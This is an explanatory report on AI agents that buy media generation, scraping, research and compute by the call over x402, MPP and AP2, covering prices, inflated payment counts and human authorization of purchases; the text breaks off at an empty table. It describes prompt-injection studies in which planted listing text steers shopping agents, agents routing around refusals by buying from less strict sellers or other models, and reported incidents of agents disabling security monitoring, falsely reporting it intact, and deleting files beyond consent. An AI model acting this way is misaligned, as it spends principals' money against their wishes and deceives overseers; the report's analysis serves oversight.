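# AI agents that buy services by the call: safety and trust when agents purchase media generation, scraping and compute

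## How an agent buys a service by the call

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps and calls on outside software along the way. Much of that software costs money, and a person usually arranges payment by opening an account with each seller, attaching a bank card and copying an API key (a password for programs) into the agent's settings. Since 2025 agents have also been able to look up a service in the middle of a task, pay for one request from a balance they control and use the answer at once, with no account at the seller and often with nobody approving the purchase. In this pay-per-call trade, each request has its own price and payment, with no subscription or contract. Sellers offer generated video, scraped web pages, research, answers from language models and computing power on these terms. The arrangement removes most of the points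 at which a person used to review a purchase, so its safety depends on what checks, if any, replace that review.

Several protocols make such payments possible. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that x402, which the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released in May 2025, has by far the most traffic. It is named after the code it uses, 402 ("Payment Required"), which is one of the numbered replies that web servers send, like the familiar 404 ("not found"). The designers of the web's protocol, HTTP, reserved 402 decades ago, but nobody ever standardized it for common use, according to the IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a draft internet standard. In April 2026 Coinbase handed x402 to a new x402 Foundation under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source projects (Linux Foundation, 2026).

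### The parties

In every purchase, the buyer agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose money it spends. The agent chooses the service and pays from a wallet, which is an account together with the secret key that signs for it. The money in the wallet is nearly always USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital token meant to keep the value of one US dollar. The provider, which sells the service, may be a large company, a single developer or another agent.

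Agents find providers through marketplaces, which are catalogues that list services, descriptions and prices in a form that programs can read. Coinbase opened one, Agentic.Market, in April 2026. Providers need not apply to be listed. According to *Introducing Agentic.Market* (Prince and Organ, 2026), a web address enters the index automatically when Coinbase's payment service handles a payment to it, if its owner has switched on a discovery feature. Coinbase's staff curate about 70 of the thousands of entries, and those rank above the rest. Circle, which issues USDC, runs a stricter catalogue. It checks each seller's payout wallet against sanctions lists and continuously tests whether each service still works.

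Many providers depend on other suppliers. On Polygon's marketplace, sellers publish by "wrapping" an existing service in software that collects the payment and forwards the request to the company that does the work. A provider that does this with a language model is a relay. Buyers can find it hard to tell which companies are in the chain. In May 2026, for example, one small seller's entry on Agentic.Market carried a general description of GLM 5.1, a Chinese chat model, but offered a video service labelled Sora 2, the name of an OpenAI model. The seller obtained GLM 5.1 through another reseller, OpenRouter.

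The last participant is the facilitator, a third party that checks and carries out payments for the provider, so the provider doesn't need its own connection to a blockchain (the shared public ledger on which USDC moves). x402's *Facilitator* describes the role as optional and stresses that a facilitator never holds the money. The provider picks the facilitator, which acts on the provider's side of the deal.

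Ling and colleagues' formal model of the system has only four parties: a shopper, a merchant, a facilitator and the blockchain. It leaves out the principal and the provider's suppliers. The model represents x402 fairly, because x402 moves money from a wallet to an address and has no messages for anyone behind either one.

### One purchase, step by step

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) illustrates the protocol with an agent that buys data from a weather service for 0.01 USDC, or one cent. The whole exchange takes seconds. The steps below follow that example and add details from x402's and Coinbase's instructions for developers.

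1. The agent's software sends an ordinary web request for the data.
2. The provider's server answers with "402 Payment Required" and a list of the payments it will accept. Each entry names a pricing scheme, a blockchain, a token, an amount, the payee's address and a time limit.
3. The agent's software picks an entry that its wallet can satisfy, and the wallet signs a payment authorization. No money has moved yet. On Base, the Coinbase-built blockchain that carries much of this trade, the usual authorization is a short message that fixes the payee, the amount, an expiry time and a number that the token's contract will accept only once.
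4. The software sends the same request again with the authorization attached. The server forwards it to the facilitator, which checks that the signature is genuine, that the wallet holds enough and that the terms match the quoted price.
5. The server does the work, for example by looking up the forecast or generating a clip.
6. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and waits for confirmation. This is settlement, the actual transfer of the money. The server then returns the result together with a receipt. If settlement fails, the agent gets another 402 reply with an explanation of the error.

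Some sellers swap the last two steps. The protocol is fast because it checks a payment separately from settling it. A server may therefore deliver the result as soon as the check succeeds and collect the money afterwards. Exa, a search company, withholds its results until the payment settles. Either order leaves one side briefly exposed, because a provider who works first may never be paid and a buyer who pays first may get nothing. Both groups of researchers found ways to exploit the gap between payment and delivery.

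The check in step 4 protects the provider against bad payments. It doesn't cover whether the principal wanted the purchase, whether the price is reasonable or whether the result will be any good. The standard signature covers the payee and the amount but not the thing bought. Base warns developers that the client software "automates payment negotiation, not trust", and advises them to treat whatever comes back as untrusted input.

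None of the six steps needs a person, though a developer can involve one. *Agentic Payments*, a guide from Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company that co-founded the x402 Foundation, includes an optional human confirmation before the client pays. Somebody still sets up the wallet and puts money in it beforehand. The promise of "no account" refers only to accounts with the seller. Coinbase's wallet for agents uses a login code sent by email, so an agent that runs entirely alone must be able to read an inbox.

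### Fixed prices and ceilings

The entry that the agent picks in step 3 also determines how the provider calculates the bill. Under the "exact" scheme, the provider quotes a price and the agent authorizes that amount. Under "upto", the agent authorizes a maximum and the provider charges for actual use, from zero up to that maximum. In Base's example, a buyer authorizes $0.10, uses $0.04 worth, and pays $0.04. x402's *Payment Schemes* adds a third scheme, "batch-settlement", for very frequent small payments. The authorizations accumulate against a channel that the buyer has funded, so fewer transfers reach the blockchain.

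Amounts in these messages are whole numbers, counted in the token's smallest unit. USDC has six decimal places, so "1000000" means one dollar and "1000" means a tenth of a cent.

The first version of x402 had only "exact", a fixed payment that suits a weather lookup but not a job whose cost is unknown until it finishes. Apify, which runs a marketplace of web scraping and automation tools, faced this problem because a scraping run may take a second or an hour. In June 2026 it opened more than 20,000 of its tools to x402, at a time when agents could buy from roughly 2,000 services. Apify's *Introducing x402 support* describes two ways to handle unknown costs. With "exact", the agent paid a $1 deposit, Apify kept a running tally against it, and the remainder went back to the wallet after an hour without activity. The agent's owner had to trust Apify's bookkeeping, as the company acknowledged.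 With "upto", the agent paid no deposit but signed for at most $1, and Apify charged the actual cost at the end. The time limit was 60 seconds for "exact" and five hours for "upto".

Other sellers charge a fixed price and limit what the buyer can request. Agent402's *Video generation (4-second clip)* costs a flat $0.20. The buyer chooses only the prompt and the shape of the picture, while the seller fixes the length, resolution and sound because they affect the cost. The GLM 5.1 seller on Agentic.Market similarly limited chat requests to 40,000 characters and replies to 2,048 tokens (fragments of words).

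An agent that signs an "exact" payment knows what the call will cost, but one that signs an "upto" payment knows only the maximum, and the provider measures the usage that determines the charge. A principal who wants to stay within a budget has to count the full maximum as spent until the final charge is known.

### Cards, prepaid balances and rival protocols

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which the payments company Stripe and the blockchain startup Tempo launched in March 2026, uses the same 402 reply but lets a provider accept stablecoins, bank cards or bitcoin at one address. Visa (2026) wrote the card specification. MPP also has "sessions", in which the agent funds a balance once and signs a small voucher with each request, and the provider collects the net sum later. According to MPP's own comparison, its core ties a payment to the exact request, while x402 leaves this to particular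 schemes and extensions. MPP clients can also buy from x402 sellers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) dates from September 2025 and, as Fortune (2026) notes, covers both credit cards and stablecoins. Its distinctive feature is the mandate, a signed record of what the principal allowed, and it can use x402 for the payment itself. Card payments tend to involve a person. In the version that Stripe's *Pay machine-payment businesses* describes, an agent's wallet software asks the customer for approval and then pays with a token that stands in for the card and has usage limits and an expiry date. Prepaid accounts remove the need for most individual payments. Exa sells agents $7 of search credit at a time, by card, and gives them a key that works until the credit runs out.

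Cards cannot serve the smallest purchases because each payment carries a fixed fee. Stripe's standard American fee, which Sacra's *Stablecoin Micropayments Enable Per-Action Commerce* cites, is 2.9% of the sale plus 30 cents. On a one-cent sale, the provider would owe about 30 cents. The fee exceeds the payment on sales below 31 cents and is still 63% of a 50-cent sale. Stripe accordingly sets a minimum of $0.50 for agents paying by card and $0.01 for those paying in stablecoin (*Machine payments*).

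Stablecoin payments also have fees, though much lower ones. Coinbase's facilitator charges nothing for a provider's first 1,000 payments and a tenth of a cent for each one after that, according to Stablecoin Insider's *How to Price an x402 API in USDC* (2026). That fee is 10% of a one-cent sale and 20% of a half-cent sale, a much larger share than a shop pays on a card transaction of ordinary size. This encourages the use of batches, sessions and prepaid credit, even though the selling point of these services is that buyers can pay for each call separately.

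Apify has made a similar change. Its *Agentic payments with x402 protocol* sets out the terms in force in November 2026. An agent makes one x402 payment of at least $1 and receives a prepaid token, which it can spend on as many runs as the balance allows. The token expires after 14 days, and Apify does not refund any remaining balance. The company still labels the arrangement experimental. The agent signs less often than under the launch terms, but its principal now bears the loss when the agent buys more credit than it needs.

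### What is on sale

Generated media is among the most expensive things that agents buy by the call, and its prices vary the most. Agent402 charges $0.20 for a silent four-second clip at 720p, which Google's Veo 3.1 Lite usually generates in about 40 seconds. In April 2026, another seller, StableStudio, charged $1.60 to $3.20 for a clip of up to eight seconds from the full Veo 3.1. skills.sh's *Media Generation with StableStudio*, a file of instructions that agents load before they buy there, listed video prices from $0.04 for the cheapest model to $12.50 for the longest Sora 2 Pro clips. Still images started at about $0.01. The file recommends Veo 3.1 as the default for video, so an agent that follows its instructions will spend several times what the cheaper models cost.

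Scraping, the automatic collection of data from web pages, costs fractions of a cent per item. Apify estimated at the launch that a dollar bought about 165 product pages from Amazon and other shops, 250 places from Google Maps with addresses and ratings, or 2,500 posts from X. A product page therefore cost roughly 0.6 cents and a post 0.04 cents.

The research agents can buy ranges from a plain search to a finished analysis. You.com's *x402* page lists web search at half a cent a call and financial research at $0.11 or $0.50, depending on how much work the system does. Over MPP, the same search costs one cent, the smallest stablecoin payment Stripe accepts. Parallel, a competitor, sells search, page extraction and longer research tasks by the request and takes cards as well as stablecoins.

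Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and an agent that buys it is often buying the work of another AI system. "Upto" suits inference because the length of an answer is hard to predict. Polygon's sample for sellers sets a ceiling of $0.05 for one call to a small language model, with up to 4,096 tokens of output, and has the seller submit the measured cost afterwards.

Computing power is the least standard of these goods. The Paypers counts compute platforms among the more than 100 services that have adopted MPP, and gives the example of a coding assistant that runs short of capacity, gets a quote from a cloud provider and pays from its wallet. Ordinary cloud prices are a reasonable guide to the size of the bill. fal's *Pricing* lists an H100, a widely used Nvidia processor for AI work, at $4.50 an hour, or $2.49 at the lowest rate. Renting a machine also differs from buying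 a scraped page because the agent decides what runs on the machine.

### An example: the product video

Suppose a small firm gives its agent a wallet with $20 in it and asks for a short video about a new product. The agent collects web pages on competing products, buys a market research report, has six clips generated, and rents an H100-class GPU for an hour to edit and render the video. The prices below are illustrative, but each is close to a real one.

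| Purchase | Illustrative price | Cost | A comparable real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 scraped pages | $0.005 each | $1.00 | About $0.006 per product page (Apify) |
| 1 research report | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 for the more thorough financial research (You.com) |
| 6 video clips | $1.50 each | $9.00 | $1.60 and up for Veo 3.1 (skills.sh) |
| 1 hour of GPU time | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.49 for an H100 at the lowest rate (fal) |
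| Total | | $13.00 | |

If the agent pays for every call separately, it makes 208 payments. Of these, 200 are for pages, which make up less than 8% of the spending, while the six clips make up 69%. The pages cost a dollar in total, but the standard card fees on them alone would come to about $60, three times the firm's whole budget. If the agent paid in USDC through Coinbase's facilitator, the provider of the pages would owe at most 20 cents in fees. The pages, the report and the clips can all have fixed prices. The GPU hour is best suited to "upto", with a ceiling of $2.50 and a smaller bill if the rendering finishes early.

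The wallet still holds $7 when the video is done, and the agent can spend it. Apify assumes that a compromised or hallucinating agent could drain the entire balance, so it advises owners to deposit only what they can afford to lose. For this firm, that means being prepared to lose $20 on a job that should cost $13.

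## How much of the trade is autonomous and between strangers

The firm in the product video example lets its agent decide what to buy, and the agent pays sellers the firm has never dealt with. Much of the risk in pay-per-call trade comes from purchases like these, where the agent makes the choice and the seller is a stranger. Public counts of x402 payments are well over a hundred million. But researchers who traced the money found that most payments on Base moved between linked wallets, and estimates of how many payments agents decided to make themselves are very rough.

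### Autonomous, scripted, approved and circular payments

A purchase is autonomous when the buyer agent decides during its task to buy a particular thing from a particular provider, and no person approves the payment before the wallet signs it. The principal may still have set a budget or approved the overall task. If the agent in the example picked the sellers, all 208 of its payments were autonomous, even though someone at the firm put the $20 in the wallet.

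An ordinary program makes a scripted payment by following fixed instructions, such as to buy a forecast from one address every hour, without a person approving the payment or a model choosing what to buy. In an approved purchase, the agent finds the service and a person confirms the payment. In a self-payment, the same party controls the paying and receiving wallets, whether a script, an agent or a person sends the money. In a purchase between strangers, the two wallets have different owners.

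Many agents fall between a script and an autonomous buyer. A developer may build in a single scraping service and leave the model to decide only when and how often to call it. Such an agent can still overspend, but a dishonest seller elsewhere on the marketplace has little chance of attracting it.

### What the blockchain records

A payment on Base leaves a public record of the amount, the time and the addresses of the payer, the payee and the facilitator that submitted it. The web request, the response and the agent's reasoning stay on private computers. A script and an agent therefore leave the same record, as *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, points out. A person clicking "confirm" before the payment doesn't change the wallet's signature either. Addresses carry no names, and one owner can create thousands of them, so the blockchain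 shows a self-payment plainly only when an address pays itself.

USDC transfers aren't even labelled as x402 payments, so *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, had to infer which ones were. It counted a transfer if it used a signed authorization and a known facilitator submitted it. Over the same 280 days, this rule gives $44.1 million. Counting every transfer with such an authorization gives $772 million, and counting everything sent by the addresses that submit those transfers gives $42.3 billion. Some data suppliers don't try to separate trade from other transfers. Dune's *Agentic payments* documentation classes all payments under x402 and its rival MPP as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence, because of the protocol they use.

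An investigator would need the agent's logs, the wallet software's approval records and the seller's delivery records to identify an autonomous purchase. No public dataset links these to the payments.

### The headline counts

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports October 2026 findings from Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics company. Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) gives totals of 165 million payments and more than $50 million across all blockchains, and credits them to the same report. According to TFTC, Coinbase gave matching figures in April, around the time Agentic.Market opened, so these totals are probably six months older than the Base count.

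Fifty million dollars over 165 million payments is an average of about 30 cents, but 87% of the payments were for ten cents or less. The other 13% must therefore have averaged at least about $1.66. An earlier Chainalysis analysis, reported by GOAT Network (2026), fits this. It found that payments of $1 or more made up 95% of the value by early 2026, up from about 49% at first. The dollar total thus depends on a small minority of payments and on who made them.

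Other counts differ widely. In the spring of 2026, Visa put x402's volume since launch at about $15.0 million over 109.6 million payments, after adjustments. That dollar total is less than a third of Coinbase's from about the same time.

Chainalysis also found that the median wallet made its first payment 73 days after its first deposit in late 2025, but only 18 minutes after it by the third quarter of 2026. About 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days. Grigera Naón reads the repeat deposits as a sign that developers are funding continuing work. That may be right, but an operator who uses a script to fill a batch of wallets and start them paying at once would produce the same pattern, and several operators have done so on a very large scale.

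### Money that returns to its owner

Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026. For the busiest payees they traced where the paying wallets got their money and where the receiving wallet sent it. Wallets that shared a dedicated funder went into one cluster. Exchanges didn't count as funders for this purpose, because thousands of unrelated customers withdraw money from the same exchange address. The researchers then sorted the payments into three groups:

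- A **fictitious** payment goes from an address to itself, or takes place in a cluster that no money ever leaves.
- An **internal** payment has both ends in the same cluster, but some of the cluster's money does go elsewhere.
- An **unattributed** payment goes to a payee outside any cluster the researchers could link to the payer.

| Group | Share of payments | Value | Share of value | Average payment |
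|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% | 82 cents |
| Internal | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% | 9 cents |
| Unattributed | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% | 63 cents |
| All | 100% | $44.1 million | 100% | 32 cents |

Much of the money behind the 30-cent figure never changed hands. In November 2025, three wallets made about 27 million payments, almost all to themselves, and then stopped within two seconds of each other. The sender of a self-payment keeps the principal, so large amounts are as easy to send as small ones. Without the fictitious payments, the average on Base, calculated from the study's totals, drops to about 19 cents.

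The largest internal cluster belongs to an operator called lnpay. A funder supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address received $415,765 and returned 98% of it to the funder. The exercise used up $6,917, or about a fiftieth of a cent per payment.

Self-payments are cheap because facilitators pay the blockchain's transaction fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators paid about $356,000 in fees for all 136.7 million payments, though a second method gave $143,000. Public rankings order services by number of payments, which gives operators a reason to inflate the count. When Coinbase began charging for each payment on January 1, 2026, volume began its largest sustained fall. At Coinbase's rate of a tenth of a cent, the November self-payments would have cost their owner about $27,000. However, some big operators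 were winding down in the same weeks, so the fee may not fully explain the fall.

The internal group is the hardest to interpret, because a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents also funds many wallets from one account. Some of these payments could therefore come from real customers. The study claims only that they aren't payments between independent parties. If the payments in every cluster identified by shared funding alone turned out to be genuine, the fictitious and internal share would fall from 85% to 72%.

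The unattributed payments may not be genuine either. The researchers trained a model on several hundred payers that seven annotators had judged, and it flagged 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. That result is weak evidence, since genuine agents also make frequent, identical, tiny payments. Stronger evidence is that only $187,861 of the unattributed money went to sellers listed in Coinbase's catalogue. The rest went to unidentified addresses, which may include private services. Independent trade over the nine months was therefore worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million, the value left after removing the fictitious payments, and the range can't be narrowed using blockchain data.

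### A snapshot from the summer of 2026

For *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), Jin, Wu and colleagues collected more recent data on August 3, covering 30 days of x402 payments on Base. They found 11.64 million payments worth $639,049, an average of about 5.5 cents each. They checked that the payer, payee and amount in each authorization matched a USDC transfer. This confirms that the payments happened, but not that the two sides had different owners.

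The study counts 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, and describes a market of repeated small purchases from a broad base of sellers. However, it counts every address that received money as a seller, and five sellers for every buyer would be strange for a market. In June, Coinbase's entire catalogue led to only 811 receiving addresses on Base. Ling and colleagues counted 175,234 paying addresses in October 2025 and 14,581 in January 2026, so the summer figure of 16,892 buyers is close to the winter low.

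Payments averaged about 388,000 a day over the summer. On June 9, a single payer and payee started trading with each other and raised the daily count by about 395,000. If that pair was still active in July, it could account for nearly all of that month's volume.

### How many of the buyers are agents

Payments between strangers can still come from scripts, so Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share, starting from $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. TRM first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Under a permissive test, a wallet counted as an agent's if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. A strict test also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller.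 Agents accounted for 0.6% of the remaining value (roughly $154,000) under the strict test and 7.5% (roughly $1.9 million) under the permissive one. TRM puts the agents' recent spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

The product video agent would pass the permissive test because it pays four different prices and averages six cents per payment, but it would fail the strict test because its job doesn't last for months. Both tests would exclude an agent that buys only one-cent forecasts from one seller, and could include a script that buys from several sellers at changing prices. Hodge concedes that requiring varied prices may leave out many real agents. The percentages are best read as a count of wallets that behave as TRM expects agents to.

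Ling and colleagues found that, among the more active payers, those using listed, apparently independent services had a strong daily rhythm, while wallets in the fictitious group paid at a nearly constant rate around the clock. The payers most likely to be real customers therefore seem to follow human hours, so people probably start the tasks, whether or not they approve the individual payments.

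### Dependence on a few companies

Coinbase's facilitator submitted 63.5% of the payments on Base in the nine-month census. The next largest, PayAI, submitted 17%. On Solana, Dexter leads with 68%. If Coinbase's facilitator fails, the sellers that rely on it can't check or settle payments until they switch to another, which could be quick if they have a replacement ready. A buyer agent can't get around the problem because the seller chooses the facilitator. A price change or security breach at Coinbase would also affect most of the market at once.

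Coinbase is also behind x402, Base and the main catalogue. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value on the three blockchains moved in USDC, which has a single issuer, Circle.

The catalogue offers much less choice than its length suggests. In June 2026 it held 25,163 entries for Base, and Ling and colleagues traced 77.5% of them to two payees, associated with the domains lowpaymentfee.com and orbisapi.com. Together these two had earned about $2,234. Only 249 of the catalogue's 811 payees had ever earned $10 or more. The researchers also sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the entries, and only 52% replied with a demand for payment. Sellers with "upto" offers had earned at most $1,041 from all their sales, so that scheme had seen almost no use by late June.

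An agent that compares ten randomly chosen entries will, on average, see seven or eight from the same two payees. If one of those payees turned dishonest or shut down, thousands of apparent alternatives would become untrustworthy or unavailable at once.

### The size of the agent economy

Even if every payment in the 30-day summer sample was a genuine purchase by an agent, trade on Base was running at less than $8 million a year. x402 has carried less than $138 million in total. The large figures people quote are counts of payments, and operators can generate payments for almost nothing.

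Blockchain data also miss some real trade. Blockchains don't record credit that an agent buys by card, and one payment can cover hundreds of purchases made with a prepaid token or in an MPP session. As more sellers adopt these methods, the number of recorded payments could fall while agents buy more. The evidence is therefore consistent with a small but growing trade, and it doesn't support claims that agents have already made a hundred million purchases on their own.

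Counting payments that operators make to themselves can make buying from strangers look safer than it is. A wallet company that divided its customers' reported losses by all recorded payments would include millions of these. Only 15% of the payments on Base went to someone outside the payer's known cluster. If all the losses fell on those payments, their loss rate would be nearly seven times the company's figure.

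## Permission to buy and human oversight of purchases

A payment to a stranger can succeed even though the principal never wanted it. In the product video example, the wallet's signature doesn't show whether the firm wanted six clips from that seller, or whether it had allowed its agent to buy them. People use "authorized" to mean that a payment was signed, wanted or permitted, partly because x402 calls the signed message a payment authorization. In practice, a payment can be one of these without being the others.

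### Intent, authorization and signature

Intent is what the principal wants. The firm wants a video that helps sell its product, at a sensible price and without legal trouble over the footage, but it has probably written down very little of this. Authorization is what the principal has allowed, through an instruction ("make a short video about our new product") and settings such as the $20 balance or a list of sellers. The signature commits the wallet to one particular payment.

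A payment's signature is equally valid whether or not the firm authorized the purchase or wanted it. Suppose the agent buys one of the $12.50 Sora 2 Pro clips. The instruction doesn't rule it out and the wallet can cover it, so the firm arguably authorized the purchase, though it would hardly have chosen to spend most of its budget on one clip. If the firm had limited the agent to three sellers and the agent bought a better clip for half the price from a fourth, the firm might be pleased with the clip, but it wouldn't have authorized the purchase. And if a listing contains planted text that tells agents to pay a $3 "compliance fee", an agent that obeys makes a payment the firm neither wanted nor authorized.

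Authorization is often the hardest to establish, because instructions in ordinary language don't specify exactly what they cover. "Make a video" may or may not cover a $0.50 market research report. A firm that puts $20 in the agent's wallet is prepared to risk that much on the job, but it hasn't necessarily approved every purchase under $20.

### AP2's mandates

Google's AP2 protocol uses mandates to narrow the gap between authorization and signature, since other parties can check a purchase against what the principal signed. The first version of AP2 has three of them:

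- The Intent Mandate describes the purchase the user has in mind. It can include product categories or exact items, acceptable payment methods, an expiry time and a "prompt playback", which is the agent's own restatement of the request.
- The Cart Mandate lists the exact goods, the price, the delivery address and the payment method.
- The Payment Mandate tells the card network and the user's bank that an agent took part, and whether the person was present.

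If the user is present, the agent puts together a cart and the merchant signs it, which commits the merchant to supplying those goods at that price. The user then sees the cart on a trusted screen and signs it, usually with a key stored in a phone or computer. If the user will be absent, the agent restates the purchase request as it has interpreted it. The user confirms this, for instance with a fingerprint, and signs the Intent Mandate. The agent can then buy later without showing anyone the cart.

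A merchant that finds an Intent Mandate too vague can ask the user to clarify it. In AP2's example, a user wants two concert tickets near the stage for up to $1,000, and three kinds of seat qualify. The merchant may ask the user to choose or may sell the cheapest. The merchant therefore decides whether the user's wishes are clear enough, even though it earns money from the sale.

Google built the first version of AP2 around the person-present mode and added full support for the other mode in version 0.2. It released that version when it donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for logging in. The Alliance confirmed the donation on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Version 0.2 replaces the Intent and Cart Mandates with a Checkout Mandate, and each mandate can be open or closed.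 An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, and a closed one covers a single finished purchase.

| Version | Person present | Person absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The user signs a Cart Mandate for exact goods | The user signs an Intent Mandate in advance |
| 0.2 | The user signs closed Checkout and Payment Mandates | The user signs open mandates in advance, and the agent signs the closed ones |

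Before a sale, the merchant's software checks the closed Checkout Mandate against the user's conditions. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, checks the payment against them too. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code for these checks and bars language models from running the user's approval screen.

These rules check the signature against the authorization, but they can't check whether the authorization matches what the user wanted, because the agent still drafts the mandate. If the agent has misunderstood the request, the mandate will contain the mistake and the user has to spot it. The first version's guide to disputes covers a case where the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the cart. The signed cart becomes evidence that the user accepted the wrong pair.

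Pay-per-call services fit this design awkwardly. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* identifies acceptable items by product number, but the firm's agent doesn't know in advance which 200 pages it will need. The documentation also notes that the item check doesn't let one open Checkout Mandate cover several checkouts, so 208 separate purchases would require 208 open mandates. Sellers could reduce that number by bundling, for example by offering all the pages as one order. The documentation includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 while the person is away, but a seller that uses plain x402 never receives a mandate.

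### Valid mandates for the wrong purchase

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether planted text could steer a purchase before anyone signs for it. They built a shopping system on AP2's person-present mode with four agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one each for the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the holder of the shopper's payment details. The shopper asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

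In ten trials with clean listings, the agent's ranking matched the shopper's request. In another ten, the researchers hid an instruction in one product's description, such as "always rank this product first", and that product came first every time. In six of these trials, the ranking clearly went against what the shopper had asked for, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly suited the request, so the influence of the hidden instruction is harder to judge. In a final ten trials, the researchers tried to extract another customer's stored data by typing instructions to the agent, and succeeded twice.

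The experiment measured rankings, not how often a shopper approved and paid for the wrong shoes. The researchers argue that a mandate built on a corrupted ranking is still cryptographically valid. This follows from AP2's design, because the signatures cover the contents of the cart but not how the agent chose them. A shopper who is present can reject the cart, but it contains a real pair of shoes at a real price and doesn't show the better pair that the agent ranked lower. If the shopper is absent, conditions in an open mandate would block a forbidden brand but still allow a poor choice of permitted brand.

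Ten trials with one request and one small, older model can't show how often this would happen elsewhere. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, planted text in marketplace listings and ran 1,440 trials on eight models. Several cheap models followed the text in 99% or more of trials, while three others never did. A principal's protection against this attack therefore depends heavily on the choice of model, and no mandate records that choice.

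### Does a wallet widen an agent's tools?

Planted text is one way for an agent to end up buying something its principal didn't foresee. There is also a more general worry, which needs no attacker:

1. Overseers bound what an agent can do by choosing its tools.
2. A funded wallet and an open marketplace let the agent add tools by itself.
3. So permission to spend is permission to use whatever is on sale.

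The first premise holds for narrow tools. An agent that can only read a calendar can't delete files. But many agents have tools broad enough to do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, a coding agent, had written standing approvals for shell commands by June 2026. Most of those approvals allowed any command, or programs such as Python that can run arbitrary code. An agent with that freedom could write its own scraper instead of buying one. With money, it could also buy things that code on the firm's machine can't supply, such as access to a large GPU or to a second language model that will produce what the agent's own model refuses to.

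The second premise depends on the wallet. If the wallet pays only addresses on a list of approved providers, the agent can browse thousands of services but buy only from those providers. AP2's open mandates can include such a list, but Louck found that none of the three commerce platforms in the study, including AP2, restricted payment destinations by default. A list of approved providers may also permit more than the firm expects. Approving Apify gives the agent access to more than 20,000 tools, approving a relay gives it access to every model behind the relay, and approving a GPU seller lets it run any program that fits on the machine. A list of individual services is more restrictive, but somebody has to maintain it, and the agent can't switch to a cheaper unlisted seller halfway through a job.

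Limits by category ("scraping, video and computing only") need less upkeep, but they depend on labels that sellers mostly write themselves and that can be wrong. One entry described a chat model but sold video. Even an accurate label doesn't reveal the purpose of a purchase. Scraping a competitor's prices and scraping its employees' home addresses belong to the same category, and one seller may offer both at the same price.

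Providers can refuse requests too, but they enforce their own rules rather than the buyer's. A video seller might refuse to generate a clip of a real politician, but a seller using plain x402 can't tell whether a firm has forbidden its agent to buy any video at all. If one seller refuses, the agent can also try others in the catalogue, so it can get whatever the least strict seller allows.

The conclusion confuses what an agent is able to do with what it is permitted to do. A firm that funds a wallet hasn't consented to every service on the market, just as an employer who hands out a company card hasn't approved everything the card could buy. The conclusion is therefore false about authorization, though it is nearly true about the agent's abilities whenever the wallet will pay any address. A spending cap limits those abilities very little, because most services sold by the call cost far less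 than $20. Before funding a wallet, an overseer should ask the same questions they would ask before installing every service in the catalogue that the wallet's rules allow.

### Agents that read permission too widely

A rule that exists only in the agent's instructions works if the agent reads it as the principal meant it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two failures of this kind that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. One agent was searching old Slack messages under an instruction not to send any. It later treated that instruction as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Another agent, while moving a program to a new system, removed the program's safety monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that the monitoring was still in place. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards.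 OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Milder cases seem to be common. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports a task in which three of four coding products deleted an old settings file without the user's consent. The study's requests were harmless, no attacker was involved, and each task could be finished safely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives similar examples from the company's own incident log. In one, an engineer asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (abandoned lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete the shared copies as well.

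Anthropic built an automatic checker to catch agent actions that the user hadn't authorized, and it missed 17% of 52 real examples. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's agreement to something narrower as consent to the action.

None of these agents was making purchases, but the error lies in how they read instructions, and there is little reason to expect it to disappear when the next step is a payment. An agent told to "get whatever you need for the video" could take that as approval for a new seller, a bigger prepaid balance or a second attempt at all six clips. A firm that cares about a limit should set it in the wallet software, so that it holds however the agent interprets it.

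### Approving every purchase

Wallet software can also pause to request a person's approval. For the product video, the main ways of doing this place very different demands on the reviewer. The times below assume that reviewing each purchase takes ten seconds and reviewing a plan takes a few minutes.

| Form of approval | Decisions before payment | Reviewer's time before payment | Spending reviewed in advance |
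|---|---|---|---|
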